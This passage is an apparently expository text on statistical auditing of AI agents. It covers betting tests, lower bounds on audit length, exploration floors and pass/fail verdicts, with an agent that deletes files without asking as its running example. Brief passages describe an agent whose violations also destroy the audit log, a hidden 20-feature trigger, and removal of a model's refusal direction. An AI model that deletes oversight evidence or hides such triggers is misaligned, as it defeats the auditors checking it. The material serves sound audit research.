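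The adaptive auditor learned to sample the weak categories most without seeing the category labels. The rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it was −0.84. Learned bets with multiple starting dates again had the highest power and needed the fewest notes, apart from an auditor who knew the weak categories beforehand. A single category makes up 3.6% of the comparisons, less than the 5% minimum for a failure. A rejection therefore means that the system falls short on some larger group, but it does not identify a single category.

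These results are good evidence that adaptive choice saves labelling effort. But the auditor in both experiments was an algorithm, and Zhou and colleagues leave audits by people, or by people working with AI agents, to future work.

### The least an audit can cost

No rule for choosing probes can reduce the expected number of trials below a certain limit. He et al. derive this limit from how hard it is to tell the true system apart from the nearest one for which the auditor's conclusion would be false.

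The measure of difficulty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log likelihood ratio that one outcome contributes. For a probe with true violation rate $p$ and an alternative rate $p'$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = p \ln\frac{p}{p'} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p'}.$$

Suppose an audit is certain to end in a "fail" verdict for the agent under test. Take any other agent that satisfies the claim, with violation rates $p'(x)$. The same audit may fail that agent with probability at most $\alpha$. If an event is certain for one agent and has probability at most $\alpha$ for the other, the outcomes that decide it must favour the first agent by an average log likelihood ratio of at least $\ln(1/\alpha)$. Each probe $x$ contributes $\mathrm{KL}(p(x) \,\|\, p'(x))$ on average, so if $N_x$ is the number of times the auditor asks it,

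$$\sum_x E[N_x]\, \mathrm{KL}(p(x) \,\|\, p'(x)) \ge \ln(1/\alpha).$$

This has to hold for every agent that satisfies the claim, including the one that the auditor's mix of probes distinguishes worst. The *information distance* is the evidence per probe in that worst case, under the best possible mix $w$:

$$I^* = \max_w \min_{p' \text{ satisfying the claim}} \sum_x w(x)\, \mathrm{KL}(p(x) \,\|\, p'(x)).$$

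The expected length of the audit is therefore at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/I^*$.

For the file-managing agent, the nearest agent that satisfies the every-probe claim has a 5% rate in D and is identical elsewhere. Only probes in D can distinguish the two agents, so the best mix consists entirely of probes in D. The distance is 0.207, the same as the growth rate of the best bet, and the lower limit is 14.5 probes. The auditor who bets 4 in D from the start needs about 18 on average, so there is very little room for improvement.

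A "pass" verdict calls for a very different mix of probes. Suppose the developer has repaired D, so that all four kinds have a violation rate of 1%. The auditor must now rule out every agent with a rate above 5% in any one kind. The best mix spreads the probes equally, the distance falls to 0.0062, and the lower limit rises to 484 probes. The earlier plan of 59 episodes in each kind takes only 236, but it passes the repaired D only 9% of the time. It can fall below the limit because the limit applies only to audits that are certain to reach their verdict. An auditor who has used the whole budget on the kind that looked worst therefore has little basis for passing the agent.

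The limit grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the violation rate and the tolerated rate. The auditor needs at least 145 probes for a kind with a 10% violation rate, and at least about 3,000 for one with a 6% rate. If none of the available probes can reveal the failure, as when the auditor can pose only situations from A, B and C, the distance is zero. The auditor then has at most a 5% chance of reaching a "fail" verdict, however long the audit runs.

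He and colleagues also describe an adaptive design that reaches the limit as the error level approaches zero. After each outcome, the auditor estimates the system's behaviour and moves towards the mix of probes that would be best if the estimate were correct. The design measures evidence by universal inference, with a fixed mixture of possible systems as the alternative. At an error level of 5%, the limit is only a rough guide. In their audits of circuits in neural networks, the median audit required 3.5 to 19 times the limit.

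### Audits inside language models

The live audits by He and colleagues tested claims about which of a language model's attention heads are enough to carry the answer to a task. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a text. In each trial, the researchers ran the model on one prompt, replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads with the same heads' outputs on a second prompt, and checked whether the model switched to the second prompt's answer. A typical claim was that some set of at most three heads produces the switch more than 90% of the time.

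The audits covered seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on up to three tasks each. A search proposed the candidate sets, and a pilot run estimated their success rates. Before the first live trial, the researchers registered the claims and a predicted range for the number of trials each would need. The audits certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials per claim. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of trials fell within the registered range. Each range was meant to contain the actual number 80% of the time, so the ranges were slightly too wide.

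Judging the same kind of claim directly from an estimate worked much worse. In earlier tests on six smaller models, the researchers computed every exact success rate and then checked claims that were false by half a percentage point. Estimates from 100 prompts supported the false claim 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts did so 16% of the time. The averaged evidence never supported a false claim in 3,600 audits.

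Another set of audits tested whether removing one direction from a model's internal activity would stop it from refusing harmful requests. In five models, 120 to 200 trials were enough to certify that it would do so for more than 90% of the requests. With the direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of 572 harmful requests, compared with 65% to 91% before.

These results come from a preprint and concern circuits inside models whose weights the researchers could read and alter. Their trials were also cheap and easy to score, whereas an auditor who pays an expert to read each transcript could not afford thousands of trials. Still, the practice of registering a predicted number of probes should carry over to audits of behaviour. A pilot that put D's violation rate between 15% and 40% would give a lower limit of between 5 and 43 probes at the best bet. The auditor could then judge,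 before the first outcome that counts, whether the budget could be enough.

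## Giving every probe a positive chance of being asked

If an auditor of the file-managing agent never asks a probe from D, a test of the every-probe claim still keeps false alarms below 5%, as it does under any rule for choosing probes. But an estimate of the average violation rate will be wrong by an unknown amount, and a search for failing kinds will miss D, the only kind that fails.

The auditor's *probe policy* is the rule that sets the asking probabilities $\pi_t(x)$. It has *full support* if the asking probability is positive for every probe the claim covers. Statisticians who study treatment effects call this condition *positivity* or *overlap*. An *exploration floor* is the stricter requirement that $\pi_t(x) \ge h$ for every probe in every round, where $h > 0$ is a fixed number.

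### Reweighting outcomes to estimate an average

Suppose the auditor asks D half the time and A, B and C one sixth of the time each. On average, 12.5% of these episodes end in a violation, nearly four times the agent's 3.3% rate in real use. To correct for the choice of probes, the auditor can multiply each outcome by a weight, which is the probe's frequency in real use divided by its asking probability:

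$$W_t = \frac{\mu(X_t)}{\pi_t(X_t)}\, Y_t.$$

Statisticians call this *importance weighting*.

| Kind | Share of real use | Asking probability | Weight | Violation rate | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1/6 | 2.4 | 1% | 0.4 points |
| B | 30% | 1/6 | 1.8 | 1% | 0.3 points |
| C | 20% | 1/6 | 1.2 | 1% | 0.2 points |
| D | 10% | 1/2 | 0.2 | 24% | 2.4 points |

The contributions add up to 3.3%. In general, given the history, the auditor asks $x$ with probability $\pi_t(x)$ and then sees a violation with probability $p(x)$, so

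$$E[W_t \mid H_{t-1}] = \sum_{x:\,\pi_t(x)>0} \pi_t(x)\,\frac{\mu(x)}{\pi_t(x)}\,p(x) = \bar p - \sum_{x:\,\pi_t(x)=0} \mu(x)\,p(x).$$

The asking probabilities cancel only for probes that have a positive chance of being asked, so the mean is right only if the last sum is zero. Since the auditor doesn't know $p(x)$, they can guarantee this for every agent only by giving a positive asking probability to every probe that occurs in real use.

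The calculation conditions on the history, so the auditor may change the asking probabilities after every outcome. A betting test of the average claim can then use $W_t$ in place of $Y_t$, with the factor $1 + \lambda_t(W_t - c)$.

Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, assume the same condition when they use data collected under one decision rule to estimate how another would perform. They note that estimation is not possible in general without it. Thompson sampling, which picks the option with the highest random draw, meets the condition in principle, as does the randomised rule of Lin, Ma and colleagues, because every option keeps a positive probability of being picked. Upper-confidence-bound rules do not, because the history completely determines their next choice. An auditor who follows SPRUCE or the greedy rule therefore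 can't reweight the outcomes to estimate an average.

The auditor also has to know the asking probabilities, and nobody can write down the probability of a hunch. The auditor can, however, record the hunch and let a random number decide whether to follow it. Suppose the auditor follows the hunch with probability 80% and otherwise draws a situation at random from real use. If the hunch is A, the asking probabilities are 88% for A, 6% for B, 4% for C and 2% for D. Every probe's asking probability is at least a fifth of its share of real use, so no weight can exceed 5.

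Weighted outcomes vary a lot, and predictions can reduce this variation. Let $\hat p_t(x)$ be a prediction of the violation rate on $x$, made before round $t$. The auditor can use

$$\sum_x \mu(x)\,\hat p_t(x) + \frac{\mu(X_t)}{\pi_t(X_t)}\bigl(Y_t - \hat p_t(X_t)\bigr),$$

which starts from the predicted average and corrects it by the weighted prediction error. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, use a version of this for experts who check species labels on wildlife records. They prove that its mean is right however bad the predictions are, provided that every group with unchecked records has a positive probability of selection.

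### How a gap in support affects each verdict

Suppose the auditor drops D and asks A, B and C equally often. The weighted outcomes average 0.9%. D makes up 10% of real use and could have any violation rate from 0% to 100%, so the true average could be anything from 0.9% to 10.9%. Running more episodes makes the 0.9% more precise but leaves the range ten percentage points wide. Li, Bi and Ding make the same point about logs from an older system. If the older system never took a certain action in a certain state, more of its logs will not show what happens when a new system takes that action there.

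Outside knowledge can narrow the range, but the conclusion then depends on that knowledge being right. If the auditor has good reason to believe that D's rate is at most 30%, the upper end falls to 3.9%, below the 5% limit.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, recommend reporting the whole range of possible values when nothing justifies a narrower one. In one of their examples, a fifth of an agent's episodes are of types that lack the human labels needed to correct an automated judge, so the agent's success rate could be anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true value is 52.5%, but extrapolating from short episodes gives 43.1%, which is outside the possible range.

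If there is a gap in support, the probes that are never asked contribute nothing to the weighted mean, so the mean can only be too low. A mean above 5% therefore still shows that the true average is above 5%, but the true average can also be above 5% when the mean is below it. For example, if D's violation rate were 60%, the true average would be 6.9%, but an auditor who never asks D would still find 0.9% and pass the agent.

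The betting test has the same asymmetry. For a "fail" verdict, the factor $1 + \lambda(W_t - c)$ has an expected value of at most 1 whenever $\bar p \le c$, even without full support. For a "pass" verdict, the factor is $1 - \lambda(W_t - c)$, and its expected value is at most 1 only if the mean of $W_t$ is at least $c$. If the auditor never asks D, that mean can be below $c$ even when $\bar p$ is above it.

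After some adjustments, a "fail" verdict is no longer conservative. An auditor might divide the 0.9% by the 90% of real use that the audit covered and report 1%, which assumes that D resembles the other kinds. If A, B and C each had a rate of 5.2% and D had no violations, the true average would be 4.7%, but the adjusted figure would be 5.2%, above the limit. Using predictions carries a similar risk, because the estimate includes the predicted rate for D and no outcome ever corrects it. If the audit scores successes instead of violations, unasked probes count as failures, so "pass" becomes the conservative verdict instead of "fail".

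### Asking probabilities that guarantee discovery

An auditor who wants to be certain of finding any failure needs more than full support. Suppose D's asking probability in round $t$ is $1/(t+1)^2$. This is positive in every round, but the probability that the auditor never asks D is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - \frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\right) = \prod_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{t(t+2)}{(t+1)^2} = \frac12.$$

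If the probability is $1/(t+1)$ instead, the chance that D has not come up within $n$ rounds is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{t}{t+1} = \frac{1}{n+1},$$

which tends to zero, so D is certain to come up eventually. The difference lies in the totals. The sum $1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + \dots$ is only about 0.64, whereas $1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + \dots$ grows without limit. "Eventually" may still be a long time, since the average wait in the second case is infinite.

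In an adaptive audit the asking probabilities depend on the history, so their total is random. The *conditional Borel–Cantelli lemma* covers this case. Apart from events of probability zero,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \pi_t(x) = \infty \iff \text{the auditor asks } x \text{ infinitely often}.$$

A test martingale gives a short proof that an infinite total is enough. Let

$$L_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 - \pi_t(x)}$$

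for as long as the auditor has not asked $x$, and let $L_n$ be zero from then on. (If $\pi_t(x)$ is ever 1, the auditor is certain to ask $x$ in that round and there is nothing to prove.) In each round $L_n$ grows by a factor of $1/(1-\pi_t(x))$ with probability $1 - \pi_t(x)$ and otherwise falls to zero, so its expected value stays at 1. Because $1/(1-u) \ge e^u$, an audit that has not reached $x$ by round $n$ has

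$$L_n \ge \exp\Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{n} \pi_t(x)\Bigr).$$

By Ville's inequality, the probability that $L_n$ ever reaches $e^s$ is at most $e^{-s}$. If the total grew without limit and the auditor never asked $x$, $L_n$ would pass every such threshold, which has probability zero. The same argument applies after any later round, so if the total grows without limit, the auditor almost surely asks $x$ infinitely often.

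For the other direction, the expected number of times the auditor asks $x$ equals the expected total of the asking probabilities. If the total can't exceed some number $K$, the expected number of times is at most $K$, so the actual number is finite with probability 1. If the total is finite but has no fixed bound, we count only the rounds before the running total would pass $K$, and then let $K$ grow.

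The auditor can also use the bound $e^{-s}$ as a practical check by recording the asking probabilities and adding them up for each probe. The chance that a probe's total reaches 3 before the auditor has asked that probe is at most $e^{-3}$, or about 5%.

An exploration floor makes every total infinite, but it can work slowly. With a floor of 2%, the chance that a probe is not asked in the first 100 rounds can be as high as $0.98^{100}$, or 13%. When the auditor asks D, the agent breaks the rule only 24% of the time. If the auditor asks D no more often than the floor requires, the chance of seeing no violation in D is 62% after 100 rounds and takes 623 rounds to fall to 5%.

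### Settling on a failure

Zhou and colleagues need a strategy that eventually stays with failing subgroups. Rejecting their auditor's null hypothesis clears the agent only in one particular audit. To draw a conclusion about the agent itself, they define a strategy as *asymptotically consistent* if, whenever there is a failing subgroup of the required size, the violation rates of the subgroups it selects converge to a value above the limit:

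$$\lim_{t\to\infty} p(S_t) > q.$$

Their Theorem 1 concerns strategies with this property. As the budget $m$ grows without limit, the auditor's null hypothesis becomes true exactly when the model's null hypothesis is false. Passing the audit would then mean that no large enough subgroup is failing.

The proof follows almost directly from the definition. In the limit, the auditor's null hypothesis is that every selected subgroup is failing from some round onwards. If this is true, a failing subgroup exists, so the model's null hypothesis is false. Conversely, if a failing subgroup exists, consistency makes the selected rates converge to a value above $q$, so they are all above $q$ from some round onwards. Showing that a particular strategy is consistent is harder.

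Asking every kind of probe infinitely often is not enough. An auditor who rotates through the four kinds asks D infinitely often but also keeps returning to A, so the selected rates jump between 24% and 1% and never converge. The auditor's null hypothesis is therefore false, and the audit can correctly report a pass. The same problem arises if the
probability of asking A never falls below 2%. It also arises if that probability shrinks like $1/(t+1)$, because A is still asked infinitely often by the Borel–Cantelli lemma.

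An auditor can stop exploring when one kind of probe seems to have a high violation rate, as long as exploration resumes if that rate turns out to be low. Suppose the auditor asks the kind with the highest share of violations so far if that share is above 5%, and otherwise draws from real use. If the auditor asked D only finitely often, the random draws would also have to stop, since each has a 10% chance of picking D. The auditor would then keep asking A, B or C because at least one of them had a share above 5%. But the share for any kind asked infinitely often converges to its true rate, which is 1% for these three, so the auditor would eventually stop choosing it. The auditor must therefore ask D infinitely often. D's share then converges to 24%, and from some point on the auditor asks only D.

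The adaptive auditor in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues also explores when it has no suspect, and it adds 5% random exploration. If that random exploration continued forever, the auditor would keep returning to sound subgroups and violate the definition of consistency, although this hardly matters in audits of at most 250 observations. Zhou and colleagues also write that regret bounds for bandit algorithms imply consistency. This claim seems to need a further argument, because a regret bound limits the total reward lost to wrong choices but allows an algorithm to return to sound subgroups infinitely often, at ever longer intervals.

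The theorem implies little about short audits. The main simulations used a budget of $m = 40$. An auditor who draws 40 situations at random from real use has a 38% chance of seeing no violation in D.

A strategy that settles on D also stops providing data for the average, because A, B and C no longer come up. An auditor who wants both conclusions has to continue drawing some probes at random from real use and keep them out of the sequence of suspects.

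### The price of a floor

Exploration uses up probes that could have gone to D. Suppose an auditor already suspects D but draws one probe in five from real use, so that 18% of all probes go to the other kinds. With a single pot of capital, reaching a "fail" verdict takes about 18 probes instead of 15 if the auditor bets nothing on those kinds, and about 23 if the auditor bets 4 on every probe, a modest increase in either case.

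A low floor is a much bigger problem when the goal is to estimate an average. In the following table, A, B and C share the remaining probability in proportion to real use. The standard error is the typical size of the estimate's error.

| D's asking probability | Weight of a violation in D | Episodes for a standard error of 1 point | Largest bet towards "pass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 200 | 0.57 |
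| 10% | 1 | 320 | 1.05 |
| 2% | 5 | 1,270 | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 20 | 4,870 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 24,100 | 0.01 |

At an asking probability of 0.1%, the estimate depends on rare violations that count 100 times each. The largest allowed bet towards "pass" shrinks because a single heavily weighted violation must not push the capital below zero. The largest allowed bet towards "fail" stays at 20 regardless of the weights, since $W_t$ is never negative.

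The table also shows that asking D half the time takes fewer episodes than sampling in proportion to real use. The best probability of asking D for this agent is about 35%, which takes about 180 episodes.

Very large weights need not ruin the estimate if they are rare. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give the example of a trial in which most patients receive a new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group receives it with probability 1/1,000. Most of the weights are 5, but the largest is 1,000. The researchers therefore construct *confidence sequences*, which are series of intervals where, with the stated probability, every interval contains the true value. The width of the intervals depends on the observed variance. The auditor doesn't need to know the largest possible weight, but every weight must be finite.

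### Floors in recent designs

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, choose test questions adaptively to estimate a new model's average accuracy. To guide the choice, they use earlier models' answers to predict which questions the new model will get right. Their main adaptive rule gives 5% of the probability to uniform sampling, so with 500 questions, each one has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of being asked.

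That floor severely restricts a betting test. If $N$ is the number of questions and $h$ the lowest asking probability, a bet that the accuracy is above a candidate value $a$ can be at most

$$\frac{1}{a + 1/(Nh)}.$$

For a candidate accuracy of 50%, this is 0.67 with uniform sampling but only 0.049 with the 5% floor, about fourteen times smaller. Hsu and Shekhar prove an upper bound on the interval's width that also grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{h}$, though they describe the bound as loose.

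In Hsu and Shekhar's simulations, the betting method did much worse with adaptive than with uniform sampling, even when they supplied the true probability of a correct answer for every question. An alternative based on likelihood ratios was less sensitive to low asking probabilities. When the methods relied on predictions, no sampling rule was best in all five simulated settings, and betting with uniform sampling was competitive in all of them. Each setting had only 16 runs, so small differences are weak evidence, but the results suggest that an auditor who wants to estimate an average should first compare any elaborate rule with uniform sampling.

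Lin, Krever and colleagues got better results from adaptive selection. They divide the records into groups and favour large groups with uncertain labels, but reserve a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability for sampling in proportion to the number of unchecked records. This caps the weights at $1/\varepsilon$, just as drawing a fifth of the probes from real use caps them at 5. On 33,403 labels from Kenya, their method needed a median of 603 expert checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an existing method. Part of this reduction comes from computing the intervals differently, but adaptive selection also lowered the median number of checks on all four datasets they tried when the interval method was held fixed.

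Positivity also matters when the auditor chooses which finished episodes a person will check. In the design of Ameur and colleagues, an automated judge scores every episode and people check a random sample. For an episode with features $v$, the probability of a human check is

$$\varphi(v) = \min\{1, \max\{\varphi_{\min}, k\,\sigma(v)\}\},$$

where $\sigma(v)$ is the standard deviation of the true outcome given those features, and $k$ adjusts the total to the budget. People therefore check uncertain episodes more often, but no episode's probability falls below $\varphi_{\min}$. The bets in the confidence sequence must also stay below $\varphi_{\min}$. With a floor of 10%, for example, no bet could reach 0.1.

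The targeted rule brought little benefit in simulations. With 20,000 episodes, its variance was 7.6% above the best achievable, compared with 7.7% for uniform checks. With 500,000 episodes, the excess fell to 1.8%. The random checks mattered far more. In a test with 48 types of episode, checking a uniform random 12% of episodes kept the average error at about two percentage points. A method that corrected the judge with a separate set of 600 human labels had an average error of 18.8 points, because types with enough labels made up only 21% of the agent's episodes. With 4,800 labels, that share rose to 80%, but the error was still 7.7 points.

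Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a similar rule in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, with a fixed floor below the overall checking rate. They check uniformly until they have at least 30 human labels, then start to learn where the uncertainty lies. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, their method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval ten percentage points wide, while the strongest competing method needed about 1,100.

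Li, Bi and Ding set no explicit floor. They minimise a measure of mismatch that becomes infinite if the auditor neglects anything the new system will encounter. For single-step probes it reduces to

$$\Psi(\pi) = \sum_x \frac{\mu(x)^2}{\pi(x)}.$$

This equals 1 if the asking probabilities match real use, 1.76 if the auditor asks D half the time and splits the rest equally among the other kinds, and infinity if the auditor never asks D. For a given number of episodes, their upper bound on the mean squared error is proportional to $\Psi$.

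The measure doesn't depend on violation rates, so it protects against failures anywhere but doesn't take advantage of what is known about where they are. Asking D half the time scores worse than sampling in proportion to real use, even though for this agent it needs a third fewer episodes to reach the same precision.

Li, Bi and Ding's full design also allows for cases where an auditor can't start an episode in the state of interest. The total visits to each state must equal the starts there plus the arrivals from other states, and they choose the best pattern of visits that satisfies this balance. They spread the probes over three rounds and update their estimates after each. To prove that the final estimate converges to the true value, they require the logs and probes together, but not the logs alone, to visit every relevant combination of state and action with a frequency above some fixed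 positive number. They report more accurate estimates than alternative designs gave in two simulated control tasks and in a driving study based on real-world logs.

An auditor who can only write prompts has less control over states, because the agent chooses the actions. If the agent begins by searching for duplicates in 20% of runs, a 2% floor for the prompt gives a 0.4% floor for the state after the search. The lower floor affects claims about what the agent does after searching, but not claims about the whole episode, since $p(x)$ already accounts for the agent's choices.

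### Sets of prompts too large to cover

The asking probabilities in a round can't add up to more than 1, so at most 50 probes can have a floor of 2%. Users can type far more prompts than that, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens. A language model that writes probes by ordinary random sampling gives each of these strings a positive probability, so it technically has full support. But for almost all of them, the asking probabilities over a thousand episodes add up to nearly zero.

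Even a small pool is difficult to cover one prompt at a time. Zhou and colleagues ran simulations with an existing pool of 448 questions. With 5% random exploration, an audit of 250 observations would reach any given question through exploration alone only about 4% of the time, so the auditor has to learn about most questions from similar ones.

One option is to make the claim about categories. An auditor can easily maintain a floor for each of the four categories and draw situations at random within each. The audit then covers each category's average rate, but it may well miss a single odd request that makes up 1% of B.

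An auditor can make claims about subgroups above a minimum size without listing categories. If a subgroup makes up at least 5% of real use, each random draw has at least a 5% chance of landing in it, whether or not the auditor has thought of it. After 59 draws, the chance of having reached that subgroup is at least 95%. But the auditor still has to recognise which episodes belong together, and then test any suspect group on fresh outcomes.

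For claims about every possible prompt, the number of probes required depends on the agent's internal structure. In *Skeleton Coding*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026) prove results of this kind about the tests a user must supply to get the right program from a coding agent. They construct a task with two possible program structures, each allowing $2^d$ programs that behave differently. Under the first structure, each test excludes at most one program, so identifying the right one takes $2^d - 1$ tests. Under the second, each test excludes half of the remaining programs, so $d$ tests are enough. For $d = 20$, the first structure requires 1,048,575 tests and the second requires 20. If the user supplies only the 20 tests that suffice for the second structure but the agent adopts the first, the chance of getting the right program is about one in a million.

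Another of their results concerns a chain of $n$ stages, each of which reads one yes-or-no input and passes one yes-or-no value to the next. The user wants to be certain that the final answer is always "no". Testing the whole chain requires all $2^n$ combinations of inputs in the worst case, while testing the stages separately takes only $4n$ tests. For 20 stages, that is 1,048,576 tests for the whole chain and 80 for the separate stages. Accepting a 5% risk of error reduces the number of whole-chain tests by only about 5%.

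Golatkar and colleagues constructed these cases to be difficult, and the programs in them are deterministic, so the results don't show how neural agents usually fail. But the results do rule out any general guarantee that a manageable number of prompts will expose every failure. For example, an agent might ask before every deletion except when a request has 20 particular features. If each feature occurs independently in half of all requests, about one request in a million triggers the failure, and an audit by random prompts would almost certainly miss it. A subgroup claim excludes failures this rare by design, but a malicious user who knows the combination could trigger the failure every time.

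An auditor with access to the software around the model may not need to search through prompts. Suppose every file deletion has to pass through one function that checks for a recorded confirmation from the user. The auditor can test that function directly, with and without a confirmation. If it works, the agent can't delete a file without a confirmation, whatever the user types.

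## Stopping the audit and wording the verdict

The auditor can stop an adaptive audit after any episode and give one of three verdicts. The auditor fails the agent if the capital bet against "the agent is within its limit" has reached 20, and passes it if a separate account, bet against "the agent is over its limit", has reached 20. If neither has reached 20 when the auditor stops, the verdict is "unresolved".

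Low capital in the first account does not justify passing the agent. With a bet of 4, ten compliant episodes in D reduce that capital to 0.11, but an agent with a 10% violation rate, double the limit, completes ten episodes without a violation 35% of the time.

Some episodes have no usable outcome because the environment crashed or the log disappeared. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, leaves a result unresolved when evidence collection fails, unless other evidence has already established harm. Bhardwaj and colleagues mark such cases "unevaluated" and exclude them from their rates. Excluding them is risky if violations destroy evidence. Suppose an agent deletes files without asking in 8% of episodes, and in half of these it also deletes the audit's log. The violation rate among the episodes the auditor can still score is 4.2%, and the agent would eventually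 pass. A safer rule is to count a missing outcome as compliant in the account for "fail" and as a violation in the account for "pass".

### Betting on compliance

To pass an agent on one kind of situation, the auditor takes as the null hypothesis that the violation probability is at least $q$ in every round, and bets on compliance:

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\bigl(1 - \lambda_t (Y_t - q)\bigr), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_t \le \frac{1}{1-q}.$$

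If the null hypothesis is true, each episode multiplies the capital by a factor whose expected value is at most 1, so Ville's inequality again limits the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 to 5%. With $q = 5\%$, a compliant episode multiplies the capital by $1 + 0.05\lambda$ and a violation multiplies it by $1 - 0.95\lambda$.

| Bet | Compliant episodes needed, no violation | Capital kept after a violation | Compliant episodes needed, one violation |
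|---|---|---|---|
| 1.053 (the boldest) | 59 | None | Can never pass |
| 0.84 | 73 | 20% | 112 |
| 0.5 | 122 | 52.5% | 148 |

The boldest bet is equivalent to the earlier plan of requiring 59 episodes without a violation. If the developer has repaired D and its violation rate is 1%, the agent has only a 55% chance of completing those episodes without a violation, and a single violation empties the account permanently. At a 1% rate, a bet of 0.84 grows the account fastest and takes about 121 episodes on average to reach the threshold. A bet of 0.5 takes about 166 but suits an auditor who expects the rate to be closer to the limit.

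Splitting the unit is a reasonable compromise. An auditor who puts half on the boldest bet and half on 0.5 can pass the agent after 70 compliant episodes, or after 176 if there has been one violation.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses the same factor to certify settings of a system built on a language model. It proves an upper bound on the chance of ever certifying a setting before it is safe, provided the set of safe settings does not shrink within each period of use. For the file-managing agent, the corresponding condition is that once D's violation rate is within the limit, it stays there for the rest of the audit.

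### Passing all four kinds

To pass the agent on A, B, C and D together, the auditor keeps a separate compliance account for each kind and waits until each has reached 20. That takes at least $4 \times 59 = 236$ episodes.

Running four tests needs no correction, as with the fixed plan of 59 episodes per kind. If D is over the limit, a false pass requires D's account to reach 20, and the other accounts can only delay that pass. This holds for any order of probes and any stopping time, and the four accounts don't have to be at 20 at the same time.

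Pooling the accounts would be a mistake. If the average of the four reaches 20, the auditor has refuted only the hypothesis that all four kinds are at or over the limit. A long run of compliant episodes in A could by itself bring the average to 20, whatever the agent does in D.

By contrast, any one of the four accounts can trigger a "fail", so D's account had to reach 80 before the auditor could name D after searching all four kinds.

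### Passing an audit before its budget runs out

Zhou and colleagues reach a pass differently, by rejecting the auditor's null hypothesis that the audit settles on failing subgroups by round $m$. From round $m$ onwards, they bet on compliance in whatever subgroups the auditor selects. With $m = 40$, a 5% limit and the boldest bet, the earliest possible pass is in round 98. That pass establishes that at least one subgroup selected from round 40 onwards was within the limit.

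The wait until round $m$ comes from their Theorem 2, the earlier result that no test can reject this hypothesis before round $m$ with probability above $\alpha$. The proof uses a second auditor who makes the same choices until round $m$ and then settles on a failing subgroup.

The proof is complete if the agent has a failing subgroup for that auditor to settle on. Otherwise it has a gap, because the comparison must involve a different agent, whose earlier outcomes may have a different distribution.

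Suppose a failing subgroup must make up at least 10% of real use and have a violation rate above 5%. Any agent with such a subgroup breaks the rule in more than 0.5% of all real use. If the auditor has a budget of $m = 1{,}000$ rounds and draws the first 598 situations from all real use, such an agent has less than a $0.995^{598}$ chance of producing no violations, which is just under 5%. The auditor can therefore reject the hypothesis that the agent has a failing subgroup as soon as all 598 are compliant. An agent that never breaks the rule is certain to pass at that point, 402 rounds before the budget ends.

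For short budgets, the conclusion is still almost right. If real use is divided into ten equal parts, 40 episodes average four per part, so at least one part has no more than four expected episodes. An agent that violates only in that part, at a rate just above 5%, still has about an 80% chance of 40 compliant episodes. A test that may clear this agent at most 5% of the time can therefore clear a faultless one at most about 6.3% of the time. Zhou and colleagues' simulations used budgets of 10, 40 and 70 rounds, with similar results, and waiting until the budget is spent is sound advice at that scale.

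### Running both tests at the full error level

Under Theorem 3, the auditor can run the tests for "fail" and "pass" side by side, each with a threshold of 20, because the two null hypotheses can't both be true. That reasoning holds, but both null hypotheses are false when a failing subgroup exists and the audit has not settled on one. In that case, neither verdict counts as an error under the theorem.

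In that case the verdict depends partly on which result the audit reaches first. The file-managing agent could fail because of early probes in D or pass because of later probes in A, and either result would be correct under Theorem 3. A reader who sees only "pass" can't tell that the verdict depended on this order.

The theorem also depends on using one limit for both verdicts. Suppose a developer wants to fail agents above 5% but pass only those below 3%. For an agent with a 4% rate, both null hypotheses are true and either verdict would be wrong, so the chance of a wrong verdict can be as high as 10%. The auditor should then require 40 in each account, which raises the minimum for a pass from 99 compliant episodes to 122.

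The 5% limits the chance that an audit both settles on a failing subgroup and passes the agent. If the auditor reacts to outcomes after round $m$, the share of passes among audits that settle on a failing subgroup can be higher. For example, an auditor who abandons D at the first violation will stay there only if D happens to look clean, so most of the audits that settle on D could end in a pass.

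### Clean records for tasks with several steps

A pass limits the violation rate per episode, but the risk over many episodes can be much larger. A user who runs 20 episodes with an agent whose violation rate is 5% has a 64% chance of at least one violation. For a task with several steps, the risk also depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works this out for tests of dangerous capabilities. The evaluators divide a dangerous task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each one, and see whether it reaches the milestone. Reaching it is the bad outcome, so a clean record contains only failed attempts. In the paper's example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, as two early Gemini models did in evaluations published in 2024. The target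 is 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% probability of ever completing the whole task.

| After a failed attempt | Attempts covered | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts the whole task again | 169 | Analytic bound |
| The agent starts the whole task again | 185 | Computer-assisted proof |
| The agent keeps all its progress | 10 | Exact calculation |

The calculation starts from the success rates consistent with the record. If the agent had the same chance $p$ at each milestone, 40 failed attempts would have probability $(1-p)^{40}$. Setting this to 2.5% gives $p = 8.8\%$. The product of the four rates is largest when they are equal, at about 1 in 16,600.

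If every failure resets the agent, it needs four successes in a row. In $B$ attempts such a run can start at only $B - 3$ places, so the chance of completing the task is at most

$$(B-3)\,p^4,$$

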